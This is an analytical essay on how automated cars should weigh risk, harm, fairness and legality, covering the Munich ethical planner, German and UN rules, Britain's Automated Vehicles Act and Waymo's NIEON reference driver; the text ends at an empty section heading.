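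The researchers began the interviews with open questions about what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency and comfort. Participants then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist on a road with a double solid line. The passenger had an important meeting, the cyclist was riding at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane was empty, although no safe passing zone was visible. The researchers asked participants what would happen next and why.

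Some participants predicted that the car would stay behind, mostly because it would be programmed to obey the law or avoid risk. Several expected the human driver to take over and pass. Only one, a specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, explicitly said that the car *should* stay behind. According to the paper, six thought it should overtake. They mentioned the cyclist's discomfort at having a car close behind her, frustration among drivers in the queue, and the risks that disrupted traffic can create.

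Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. A car may act pragmatically when strict legal compliance gets in the way of legitimate values such as comfort or efficiency, but only if safety is fully maintained. The car should obey the law by default and may depart from it only within careful limits, when a rule conflicts with something more important.

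The guidelines are close to the ranking with a tolerance for delay, since they let a car cross the line to save time only under certain conditions. They don't specify how much delay justifies crossing. The "fully maintained" condition is also hard to apply, because driving in the oncoming lane nearly always adds some risk. Read strictly, it would forbid the overtake that most of the experts who took a position supported.

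The support for breaking the rule is limited, because the researchers asked for predictions and only some participants volunteered an opinion about what the car should do. The paper also lists one expert among those who wanted the car to overtake, then describes the same person as favouring strict rule-following on principle. The study is better evidence of the reasons specialists consider relevant than of how many would accept the manoeuvre.

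One participant said that UK law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Where the law contains such an exception, the car needs no permission to break a rule, and engineers can write the exception into the line rule. This is better than a general licence to break the law for efficiency, because lawmakers have set the condition and an evaluator can check it.

### Germany's rules for unavoidable harm

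Censi and colleagues wanted public regulation, rather than engineers, to set the priorities concerning safety and liability after an informed debate. Germany had already begun to do so in 2017, when its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first ethical guidelines from a government on the subject.

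When harm is unavoidable, the Commission puts human life before property and animals. It forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the situation, and the Commission concluded that such decisions could not be standardised, or programmed in a way that was beyond ethical question.

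A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act turned part of this into law for driverless vehicles in approved areas. These vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option harms some interest, the system must consider how important each interest is, with human life first. If every option endangers human lives, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

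A programmer can derive some definite requirements from these texts. The car should hit a parked vehicle instead of a person. Its crash calculations must not use most of the features that Moral Machine varied, such as sex and age, so a system like Noothigattu and colleagues' would have to discard much of what it learned from voters. Removing those features from a modular system is fairly easy. An end-to-end network has no "age" variable to delete, but it could respond differently to a child's appearance. Engineers could test for this by changing only the pedestrian's appearance in a simulated emergency and checking whether the car takes the same path. They would have to distinguish such a bias from ordinary caution, since slowing near children because they may run into the road is not a judgement about whose life matters more.

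The rule that life comes before property is harder to apply when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that swerving would certainly wreck an empty parked car, while continuing would carry a one in ten million chance of killing someone. Under a strict ranking, the car would have to swerve. It also could not make deliveries, because every trip puts someone's life at some risk for an economic benefit. The programmer therefore must decide how much risk to accept, and neither the ranking of life above property nor the ban on personal features specifies that amount.

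The distinction between reducing injuries and offsetting victims is also difficult to program. Goodall's formula for finding the least harmful path looks like general programming to reduce injuries. But if one path would certainly kill one person and another would certainly kill two, it selects the first. The programmer would need a further rule for when minimising harm becomes offsetting victims.

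If nobody writes a standard rule for dilemmas, the outcome will depend on the car's emergency braking or on whatever its planner learned in training. Li and Okhrin's driving reward, for instance, treated hitting a pedestrian as no worse than leaving the road. The Commission had good reason to doubt that any formula would be beyond question, but without a written rule, the car may follow one that nobody has examined.

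### The dispute over trolley cases

Philosophers call such choices trolley cases, after a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Many researchers think these cases have received too much attention. According to Chen and colleagues, Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that real drivers manage probabilities over time, rather than making a single choice between two options whose outcomes they know in advance. Chen and colleagues also report Lin's argument from the same year that routine design decisions, such as how closely to follow another car or how to pass a cyclist, are moral choices about risk. Suryana and colleagues give further examples from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, including a car approaching a crossing with poor visibility and one turning left across oncoming traffic.

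The scale at which fleets operate supports this side. If a fleet passes 10 million cyclists a year and its passing rule adds a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury each time, the rule will cause about ten serious injuries a year. A company could spend years studying whether a car should hit one person or five without noticing these injuries.

Censi and colleagues take the opposite view, that trolley problems are "not idle philosophical speculations" for a car that must solve them in a split second. A planner has to output something even when every trajectory is terrible, so under their rulebooks no situation counts as impossible. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the adjacent lane, nearly entering oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Wongpiromsarn mentions a Tesla in Romania that hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid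 a person who had fallen onto the road. In both cases the swerve moved danger from one person towards another, although the outcomes were not certain, as they are in the thought experiment.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling also defended trolley cases in his 2020 article *Why trolley problems matter for the ethics of automated vehicles*, although Suryana and colleagues list him among the critics. Artificial cases are worth keeping partly because they can isolate what a principle implies. Ranking blame above harm looks safe in ordinary traffic, where the car can avoid both. Censi and colleagues needed two imaginary vehicles to show that this ranking could make the car choose the faster collision.

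Trolley cases are therefore useful for finding faults in a written ranking, even if they are rare on the road. They are a poor basis for deciding how a car should usually drive, such as how long it should wait behind a cyclist. They can also draw attention to the wrong moment. In Wongpiromsarn's example, the car has 25 metres to prepare for a pedestrian who may never step out. An evaluator who judged only the final swerve would miss the earlier decision to approach her at 15 m/s.

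## Measuring risk, harm and fairness on the road

To judge whether a car should have approached a pedestrian at 15 m/s, an evaluator has to estimate how likely the car was to hit her and how badly a collision would have hurt her. Researchers usually multiply the two estimates to get the risk. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, a 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.01. A 1% chance of the worst possible harm is the same risk, although many people would not regard the two as equally bad.

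A planner can't apply a principle such as "share risk fairly" until engineers give it a list of the people affected, the probability of a collision with each of them, a scale of harm and a rule for combining the results. Most of the moral argument is about the combining rule, but choosing the other inputs also involves moral judgments.

### Two ways past a cyclist

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, pictures a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left makes the cyclist safer and the car's passenger less safe. Suppose that trajectory A passes close to the cyclist and trajectory B passes close to the lorry, with these invented risks, which are far higher than in ordinary traffic:

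| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Difference | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.006 |

Total risk favours A. Equality favours B, and so does concern for the worst-off person, because B lowers the highest risk that anyone bears. If a planner adds total risk with weight $w_T$ and the highest risk with weight $w_W$, it chooses A only if

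$$0.011\,w_T + 0.010\,w_W < 0.012\,w_T + 0.006\,w_W,$$

which means that $w_T$ must be more than four times $w_W$. "Share risk fairly" doesn't specify whether it should be.

The table also leaves out the lorry driver, who would suffer little harm in a collision with the car. If he is included, the risks in B are no longer perfectly equal, because he bears almost no risk while the other two bear 0.006 each.

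### The Munich planner

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present the best-known attempt to build such principles into a planner. They believed their planner was the first to follow the recommendations of a European Commission expert group on automated driving, which had advised against relying on a single ethical principle. The planner generates many trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to each road user. It then follows the trajectory that scores lowest on its cost function and plans again at the next time step.

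The cost consists of comfort, lost time and risk. The risk part, slightly rearranged from Geisslinger's dissertation, is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)\,R_i \;+\; w_E\,D \;+\; w_M\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of road users the car has detected, $R_i$ is the risk to person $i$, and $H_i$ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision. As in EthicAR's ethical cost, the three terms measure the average risk (least total risk), the average difference $D$ between two people's risks (equal treatment) and the worst harm (priority for the worst off). A misprint in the 2022 version makes the total-risk term cancel itself out.

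The number $r_i$ measures how responsible person $i$ is for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1. If a cyclist has run a red light and the planner gives her $r_i = 0.5$, her risk counts half as much in the first term. The planner calculates the area she could legally reach and treats her as responsible for any collision outside it. Geisslinger and his co-authors hoped this would discourage pedestrians from taking advantage of automated cars by stepping in front of them, knowing they will stop. They left the exact values open and accepted that traffic rules don't always settle who is responsible, since a pedestrian may run into the road because someone is chasing her.

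The planner's version of "priority for the worst off" minimises the greatest possible *harm*, whatever its probability, whereas the example minimises the greatest risk. Suppose a collision would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.8 on either trajectory, and her risk is lower on B only because a collision is less likely. If the passenger's harm is below 0.8, the greatest harm is 0.8 on both trajectories, so this term does not favour B.

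Equality can also perversely favour making the safest person less safe, even if nobody else benefits. Raising that person's risk by a small amount $\delta$ increases the average risk by $\delta/n$ but reduces the average difference by $2\delta/n$, so it lowers the planner's cost if $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2022 tests, which meet this condition.

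Dividing by $n$ also means that each person's danger has less weight when the car detects more people. In the example, A's average risk is 0.0055. If the car also detects 18 people on the pavement who are in almost no danger, the average falls to 0.00055, while the penalty for losing time stays the same. The cyclist is in as much danger as before, but that danger now has a tenth of the weight against a delay in the first term.

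A separate principle, the maximum acceptable risk, limits this trade. The planner may choose a trajectory above the limit only if no valid trajectory is available, and then it considers only risk, not time or comfort. The limit can't be zero, because the car would never move. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car followed a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. It overtook when there was no limit but stayed behind when he set the limit at $10^{-7}$, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking.

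For each person, the planner uses the risk at the most dangerous moment of the trajectory, since the risks of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent and can't simply be added. It looked two seconds ahead in the scooter test, and Geisslinger found that one second was too short to assess an overtaking manoeuvre properly. Even two seconds leaves out dangers that develop more slowly. According to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, staying behind another vehicle may pose little risk at first, but prolonged hesitation can make the situation unsafe as traffic changes.

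### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a baseline planner that didn't account for risk. In the 100 most dangerous moments for each group, the ethical planner put its own car at about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and other people at less.

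The dissertation repeated the comparison with weights from a survey and tested three of the principles separately. The table shows the total harm from the simulated collisions, on the planner's own scale. "Others" also includes "vulnerable" road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Others | Vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
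| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (combined) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all made the largest difference. Even the selfish planner caused only slightly more than half as much harm as the baseline. The ethical planner reduced total harm by only another 2%, but vulnerable road users suffered less than half as much as under the selfish planner. Most of the harm shifted away from them went to people in other vehicles, whose harm rose by 1.07, compared with 0.51 for the automated car, although Geisslinger describes the shift as being to the automated car.

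The results give little support for combining the principles. Minimising total risk alone caused slightly less harm overall than combining them, and protected vulnerable road users almost as well. Equality alone protected those users best, but compared with minimising total risk alone, it reduced their harm by 0.69 units while increasing harm to everyone else by 6.03 units.

The principle of minimising the greatest harm is meant to help the worst off, but it left vulnerable road users worse off than the selfish planner did. A likely reason is that it ignores probability. In a hypothetical choice from the dissertation, the principle favours guaranteed harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0 to each. A planner that follows it will sometimes choose a probable collision to avoid a worse one that was very unlikely.

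Adding a maximum acceptable risk of $10^{-5}$ to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a much larger reduction than switching from selfish to ethical planning. With a stricter limit of $10^{-6}$, total harm was higher, at 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulator, where other vehicles follow fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows down or stops.

This limitation affects all the figures and also prevented the team from testing responsibility, since only the automated car could avoid a collision. The number of collisions was small, and the harm scores came from the same model that the planner used to choose its trajectories. TUM (2023), the university's press office, announced that road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow, but the results in the dissertation come from simulation.

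Passengers might object to the ethical planner even if the results held up on real roads. The average risk to its own car was $3.42 \times 10^{-5}$, about 49% higher than the $2.29 \times 10^{-5}$ under the selfish planner, although both were small. A manufacturer that advertised passenger safety would therefore have a reason to choose the selfish planner.

### Choosing the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues did not claim to know the right weights and wanted society to agree on them. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied critically in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises their reply as saying that the planner takes some of its principles out of context, and that in some situations they directly oppose each other. The second point is true but not a decisive objection,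 because a weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts. It does mean that much of the planner's moral content is in the weights.

Geisslinger tried to find weights with an online survey. Each of its nine questions offered two ways of distributing risk between two people, and the respondent chose one without knowing who the people were. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other safe. The second gave one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Each answer ruled out some combinations of weights, so the nine answers narrowed down the respondent's priorities.

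After Geisslinger removed people who had answered implausibly fast, 247 respondents remained. On average, they gave total risk a weight of 53.5%, greatest harm 34.7% and equality 11.7%. A combination of these principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of respondents, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the model describes most respondents' choices fairly well. But four in five respondents were men, most were German and many were in their twenties. They also disagreed widely, especially about greatest harm, so the averages do not represent a consensus.

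The percentages are also easy to misread, because equality can decide the planner's choice even with a weight of only 11.7%. In the cyclist example, B's average risk is only 0.0005 higher than A's, while the difference between the two people's risks is 0.009 smaller. The planner would choose A only if average risk had more than 18 times the weight of equality. In the survey it has less than five times the weight, so the planner chooses B as long as greatest harm is the same for both options.

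The greatest-harm term is even harder to transfer from the survey to the road. The survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, but collisions in traffic are far less likely. Because the term ignores probability, it would then far outweigh the other two, so the exponent $\gamma$ reduces it to a similar size. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore partly determines what the respondents' 34.7% means.

Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a later book, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. To decide, people would need to understand more than a set of percentages. Engineers could show them what a car would do in several situations under different weights and ask which behaviour they accept.

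### Value-laden terms

Many numbers in the planner stand for words that seem clear but are too vague to program. For example, the United Nations body that regulates vehicles requires that an automated vehicle cause no "non-tolerable risk". The programmer has to turn "tolerable" into a limit such as $10^{-5}$ and decide whether it applies to each manoeuvre, each journey or each year. This choice matters because a car that made 1,000 independent manoeuvres a day, each with a risk of $10^{-5}$, would accumulate an expected harm of about 0.01 a day, or 3.65 a year.

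Franziska Poszler, who helped design the Munich planner, treats this problem most directly in the dissertation *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024). It proposes a model for decisions in hazardous traffic situations and lists value-laden terms that need technical specification. It also draws on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's hierarchy, in which general values lead to norms and norms lead to design requirements. For example, "fairness" might lead to the norm that nobody should bear a disproportionate risk, and then to a requirement that no manoeuvre put more than a certain risk on any one person. People who agree about fairness may still disagree about the norm or the number, and writing out the steps helps them see where the disagreement begins.

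### Augmented utilitarianism

In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) propose a hybrid system in which neural networks recognise objects and predict movements, while an explicit goal function, the formula the car tries to optimise, contains the ethics. They want society to supply both the terms in this formula and their weights. Developers would be responsible for how well the car pursues its goals, and regulators would check the goals.

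Their ethical framework is augmented utilitarianism. Like ordinary utilitarianism, it compares outcomes, but its measure of harm can also depend on the agent, the action and the experience of the person affected. For instance, this measure could treat an injury as worse if the car caused it by running a red light, or count the fright of a cyclist whom the car passes too closely.

Gros and colleagues would build the function in steps:

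1. Researchers draft a list of attributes, guided by autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Their first list includes physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle.
2. Members of the public rank the attributes in a high-risk and a low-risk situation, explain their reasoning and suggest anything missing.
3. Researchers revise the list, and regulators check it against the law.
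4. They repeat the process as people's values change.

Letting respondents add attributes improves on Moral Machine, where participants could choose only between outcomes the researchers had designed. The explanations are useful too. Gros and colleagues point out that when Moral Machine's visitors spared a child, nobody could tell whether they thought children were more vulnerable or believed that everyone deserves a chance to live a certain number of years.

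The 2024 paper proposes this method but doesn't produce a finished goal function. A ranking would not be enough to produce one, because people who put physical damage above legality haven't said whether a car may cross a solid line to reduce a cyclist's risk from 0.010 to 0.009. If most respondents share a prejudice, the legal review would catch it only if it is illegal.

### What the harm scale leaves out

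The Munich planner estimates harm from the change in speed that a collision would cause, written $\Delta v$, and from the part of the vehicle that is hit:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The team chose the constants $c$ to fit crash records from a US government database, with separate sets for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. $H$ is the estimated probability of at least a serious injury and doesn't include property damage.

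Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But the scale counts every injury from "serious" upwards alike, so a collision that would almost certainly break someone's leg can score nearly as high as one that would almost certainly kill her. Once $H$ is close to 1, slowing down further hardly lowers it, even if the lower speed would save her life.

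Past crashes are also an imperfect guide. The database covers American cars and roads, and includes only crashes reported to the police. It therefore probably overstates the harm of minor collisions, many of which go unreported. The records would also have biased the model against front-seat passengers, so the team made the two sides of the car equivalent. That correction was sensible, but it shows that fitting a model to data still requires moral judgement.

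### Vulnerability and personal features

The harm model leaves out age and sex, in keeping with rules such as Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. But it distinguishes cyclists from people in cars, which could also look like weighing people by their characteristics.

A good reply is that the model predicts more severe injury to a cyclist than to a lorry driver from the same impact, but then counts a harm of 0.8 equally whoever suffers it. Ignoring vulnerability would mean wrongly treating a collision at 30 km/h as equally bad for both.

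However, the same reply would also justify including age, which predicts injury too. An impact that bruises a 20-year-old can kill an 80-year-old, so a model that included age would estimate harm more accurately and usually give older pedestrians more protection. It would also steer the car towards the younger of two pedestrians if it had to hit one. Similarly, a model that included helmets would tend to steer the car towards a cyclist who wears one, penalising her for being careful.

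Accuracy alone therefore can't determine which features belong in the model. A better reason to distinguish cyclists from car occupants is that they have different amounts of protection in traffic, and nearly everyone belongs to both groups at different times. A car can also detect a bicycle much more reliably than a person's age. These reasons don't justify every use of the distinction, and helmets remain a difficult case.

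The responsibility term raises a more serious concern. The Munich planner gives everyone in a motor vehicle a small $r_i$ that depends on the vehicle's mass, even if the driver has done nothing wrong, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. Unlike the harm model, this term changes how much a person's risk counts. The risk to a child in the back of a large car would count slightly less than the same risk to a child on a bicycle, although neither chose the vehicle. The policy may be defensible for drivers, but the planner cannot apply it to them alone.

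### When the probabilities are wrong

The planner's collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The network represents each prediction as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely position. Geisslinger points out that this distribution can extend beyond the road, for instance into a building. The planner then underestimates the chance of a collision, because some of the probability that should be on the road is assigned to places the road user can't be.

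Whether such an error changes the verdict depends on which estimates it affects. In the cyclist example, A has the lower total risk by only 0.001. If the true risk to the cyclist on A is more than 10% above the estimate of 0.010, and the other estimates are right, B has the lower total. If the planner underestimates her risk on both trajectories by the same proportion, her true risk must be more than 25% above the estimates for B to have the lower total. If it underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion, the ranking doesn't change, but the car could still exceed its maximum acceptable risk without detecting it.

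Geisslinger's model includes only errors in prediction, not mistakes about the car's own position or about which objects are present. These mistakes can matter more. If the car doesn't detect the cyclist, she is left off the list, and A's total falls to 0.001, against 0.006 for B. The planner would then choose A and pass close to her, and a record of its calculation would show no unfairness, because only one person was on the list.

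Tolksdorf and colleagues also point out that the car estimates everyone's risk from its own point of view. Suppose it overtakes a slower vehicle through the driver's blind spot and pulls in front. The car may rate the manoeuvre as safe because its estimate uses its own planned path, which the other driver can't predict. They therefore built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do. The car may merge into a small gap if other drivers can predict its movements well, but otherwise it waits for a larger one.

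In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that balanced its own point of view with those of other road users exposed its own car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than a planner that considered only its own, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only other people's points of view did worst overall, because it put its own car in too much danger.

The 8% to 22% reductions are in the danger as other drivers would estimate it, not in expected injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated drivers never reacted to the car, so a surprised driver could not swerve or brake. Reducing the danger others perceive may still matter morally in its own right, and Gros and colleagues' "psychological damage" could cover such danger.

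Tolksdorf and colleagues also claim that the Munich planner ignores how the severity of a collision would differ for each party. That is incorrect, because the planner's harm model depends on both vehicles' masses and has a separate version for cyclists and pedestrians. Their criticism about uncertainty is fair, and Geisslinger acknowledges that risk is harder to assess morally when the only information comes from the car's point of view.

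An evaluator can deal with some of these errors by calculating how large a mistake would reverse each verdict. In the cyclist example, total risk favours A, but a 10% underestimate is enough to reverse that verdict. The highest individual risk favours B, and would favour A only if the cyclist's true risk on A were at least 40% lower than the planner's estimate. If collision probabilities are typically uncertain by 20%, the verdict for A based on total risk is too weak to rely on, but the verdict for B based on the highest individual risk still holds.

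## Judging a whole vehicle: reference drivers, testing and law

Regulators approve a type of car before it makes millions of decisions, most of which nobody will review. Judging a single manoeuvre isn't enough to decide whether the car should be on the road, so they have to judge the vehicle as a whole. To do that, they need something to compare it with and enough evidence to make the comparison.

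### Passing for human

The moral Turing test compares a machine with people. In Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2000 paper, Allen, Varner and Zinser considered restricting the conversation to morality, so that a machine would pass if judges could not reliably pick it out. But this rewards a machine for talking well, and judges might recognise a machine because it behaves better than people do. They therefore also considered a version in which the judge reads about actions by a person and by a machine and decides which is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't choose it significantly more often than the person.

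HAVA's statistical comparison with simulated human drivers resembled the first version. A car can pass such a test only if it also copies the drivers' bad habits.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object that the test rests on imitation. They argue that a machine could pass by deception, with inadequate reasoning, or while behaving worse than it should. For example, a car might stay behind a cyclist only because it has misclassified her as a slow moped, and a judge who watched the drive would see nothing wrong. They would prefer that designers build systems that represent their norms explicitly and transparently, so that evaluators can verify how the systems make decisions.

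Their criticism of imitation is convincing, but their remedy is hard to apply to an end-to-end network, which may contain no explicit norms to verify. An evaluator can still test such a car's behaviour against a written standard, which is weaker than verifying its reasoning but better than asking whether the car passes for human.

### The United Nations rules

Regulators still compare automated vehicles with human drivers, but with good ones. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come in two versions with a shared technical foundation. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan,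 and they recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says each signatory is expected to start incorporating the template into its own rules or explain in writing why it can't.

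The binding version is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 would have to object to stop it. That seems unlikely, since those who voted in June were unanimous.

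The Regulation requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a passage quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley quotes more specific duties from the draft template, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Goodall's swerving car would violate that duty. Sidley also notes that the template sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology.

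Manufacturers must present a safety case, made up of claims about the car, arguments for them and supporting evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car yields at pedestrian crossings, argue that its tests cover the kinds of crossing the car will meet, and supply the results. Authorities review the safety case and audit how the company manages safety, and the company must report on the car's performance after it goes on sale. A co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to reports of the UN meetings reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

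This partly provides the accountability that Arnold and Scheutz wanted, because a manufacturer has to give reasons that an authority can examine. But the reasons are for believing the car is safe, and the car's own software need not represent any norms.

The rules also leave manufacturers to work out what a competent and careful driver would do. In May 2026, Britain proposed official guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a driver, or check it against a list of good driving behaviours. A later proposal adds that no single approach is presumed better, so two manufacturers could meet the same requirement by comparing their cars with different drivers. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal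 for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), probably after the Regulation takes effect.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. When judging safety, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

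This statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport published it on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

The draft contains ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively and behaving predictably. Under one, cars should minimise risk to everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The Department for Transport left out explainability because it thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can handle it better. A car could therefore satisfy all ten principles even if nobody could explain its decisions, a problem Goodall's third phase was meant to prevent.

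The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, and collision figures are available only after the government has authorised a car.

### Actual drivers or an ideal one

"Careful and competent" could describe many real people, or a driver so good that nobody matches her all the time. The Department for Transport places the standard above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. That reason doesn't determine how far above average the standard is.

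The phrase comes from British road law, which uses it to judge human drivers. A court deciding whether someone drove carelessly asks what one would *expect* of a competent and careful driver. The standard can't simply describe what people do, because speeding doesn't become careful when most drivers on a road exceed the limit.

Regulators can use real drivers to define a "careful and competent driver" more precisely. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a definition for automated lane-keeping systems under which such a driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Once regulators have made the normative decision about which group to use, researchers could settle the factual question of how its members drive by putting them in a car and measuring it.

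Britain's tenth draft principle makes the same division. Under it, comparisons with human drivers should use data sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Tesla's study of speeding in Europe would do badly under this principle because it used the surrounding traffic as its standard. Leaving out rule-breakers can still leave bad habits in the data. For example, where the law sets no minimum distance, a driver can pass a cyclist too closely without breaking a rule.

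Some people who responded to the government thought the standard was too low for machines that don't get tired. The Department replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that extra requirements would delay cars expected to make roads safer. The argument about delay depends on what the cars replace. A careful and competent car is an improvement on an average driver, but if the cars replace professional drivers who already meet the standard, or draw passengers away from trains, the benefit may be small or negative.

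### How a reference driver works

A reference driver is a model of a competent human driver. Evaluators put the model and an automated vehicle into the same simulated emergency and check whether the vehicle does at least as well.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a stationary obstacle appears 50 metres ahead. A reference driver who responds after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs

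$$20 \times 0.75 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 43.6 \text{ m}$$

and stops in time. If the modellers choose a response time of 1.25 seconds, she needs 53.6 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (16 mph). An automated car that hit it at 5 m/s would fail against the first driver and beat the second.

Waymo tested its system in simulations of real crashes. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its autonomous cars may be superhumanly safe*, the system avoided 82% of the crashes in which it had to respond to another vehicle. But some of the original drivers may have been drunk, drowsy or distracted, and outperforming them would prove little. Waymo later published a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) calls NIEON "an ideal human state for driving". It never looks away or gets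 tired, so no real person drives like it all the time.

The Robot Report explains that NIEON's response time varies with how a situation develops, and is measured from when the situation begins to surprise the driver. Waymo fitted the model to the responses of real drivers whose eyes were on the road. The standard is partly descriptive, because the response times come from real people, and partly ideal, because the model assumes that they are always at their best.

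Waymo tested NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the simulated crashes, according to Techyes' *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance*, and Waymo reported 75% for its own system. Judging by these percentages, the sample seems small. If there were 16 crashes, for example, the difference would be two crashes.

NIEON also covers only the last moments before a crash. Each simulation gives the NIEON driver model the same approach as the system under test, including its speed and position. If the car approaches a pedestrian at 15 m/s when it should have slowed to 8 m/s, the model also approaches at 15 m/s, so the car can match the model's performance despite driving carelessly. The test therefore has to be combined with others that judge how the car got into the situation, and Waymo uses several.

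*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON as an acceptance criterion. Changing the model's parameters makes the test stricter or more lenient. The intercept, which adds to the response time, is larger for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Waymo's cars therefore have to beat a faster-reacting driver when a pedestrian is at risk. Giving more protection to people who have no car to protect them is reasonable, but it is a moral decision that the company made by setting a parameter.

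Developers also help produce the science behind such models. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) proposes a newer model of how people avoid collisions. Four of its authors worked for Waymo, which also funded part of the research at Delft. A regulator who relied on the model would want people without a stake in the result to check its parameters, although Waymo's involvement doesn't make the model wrong.

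### What good driving consists of

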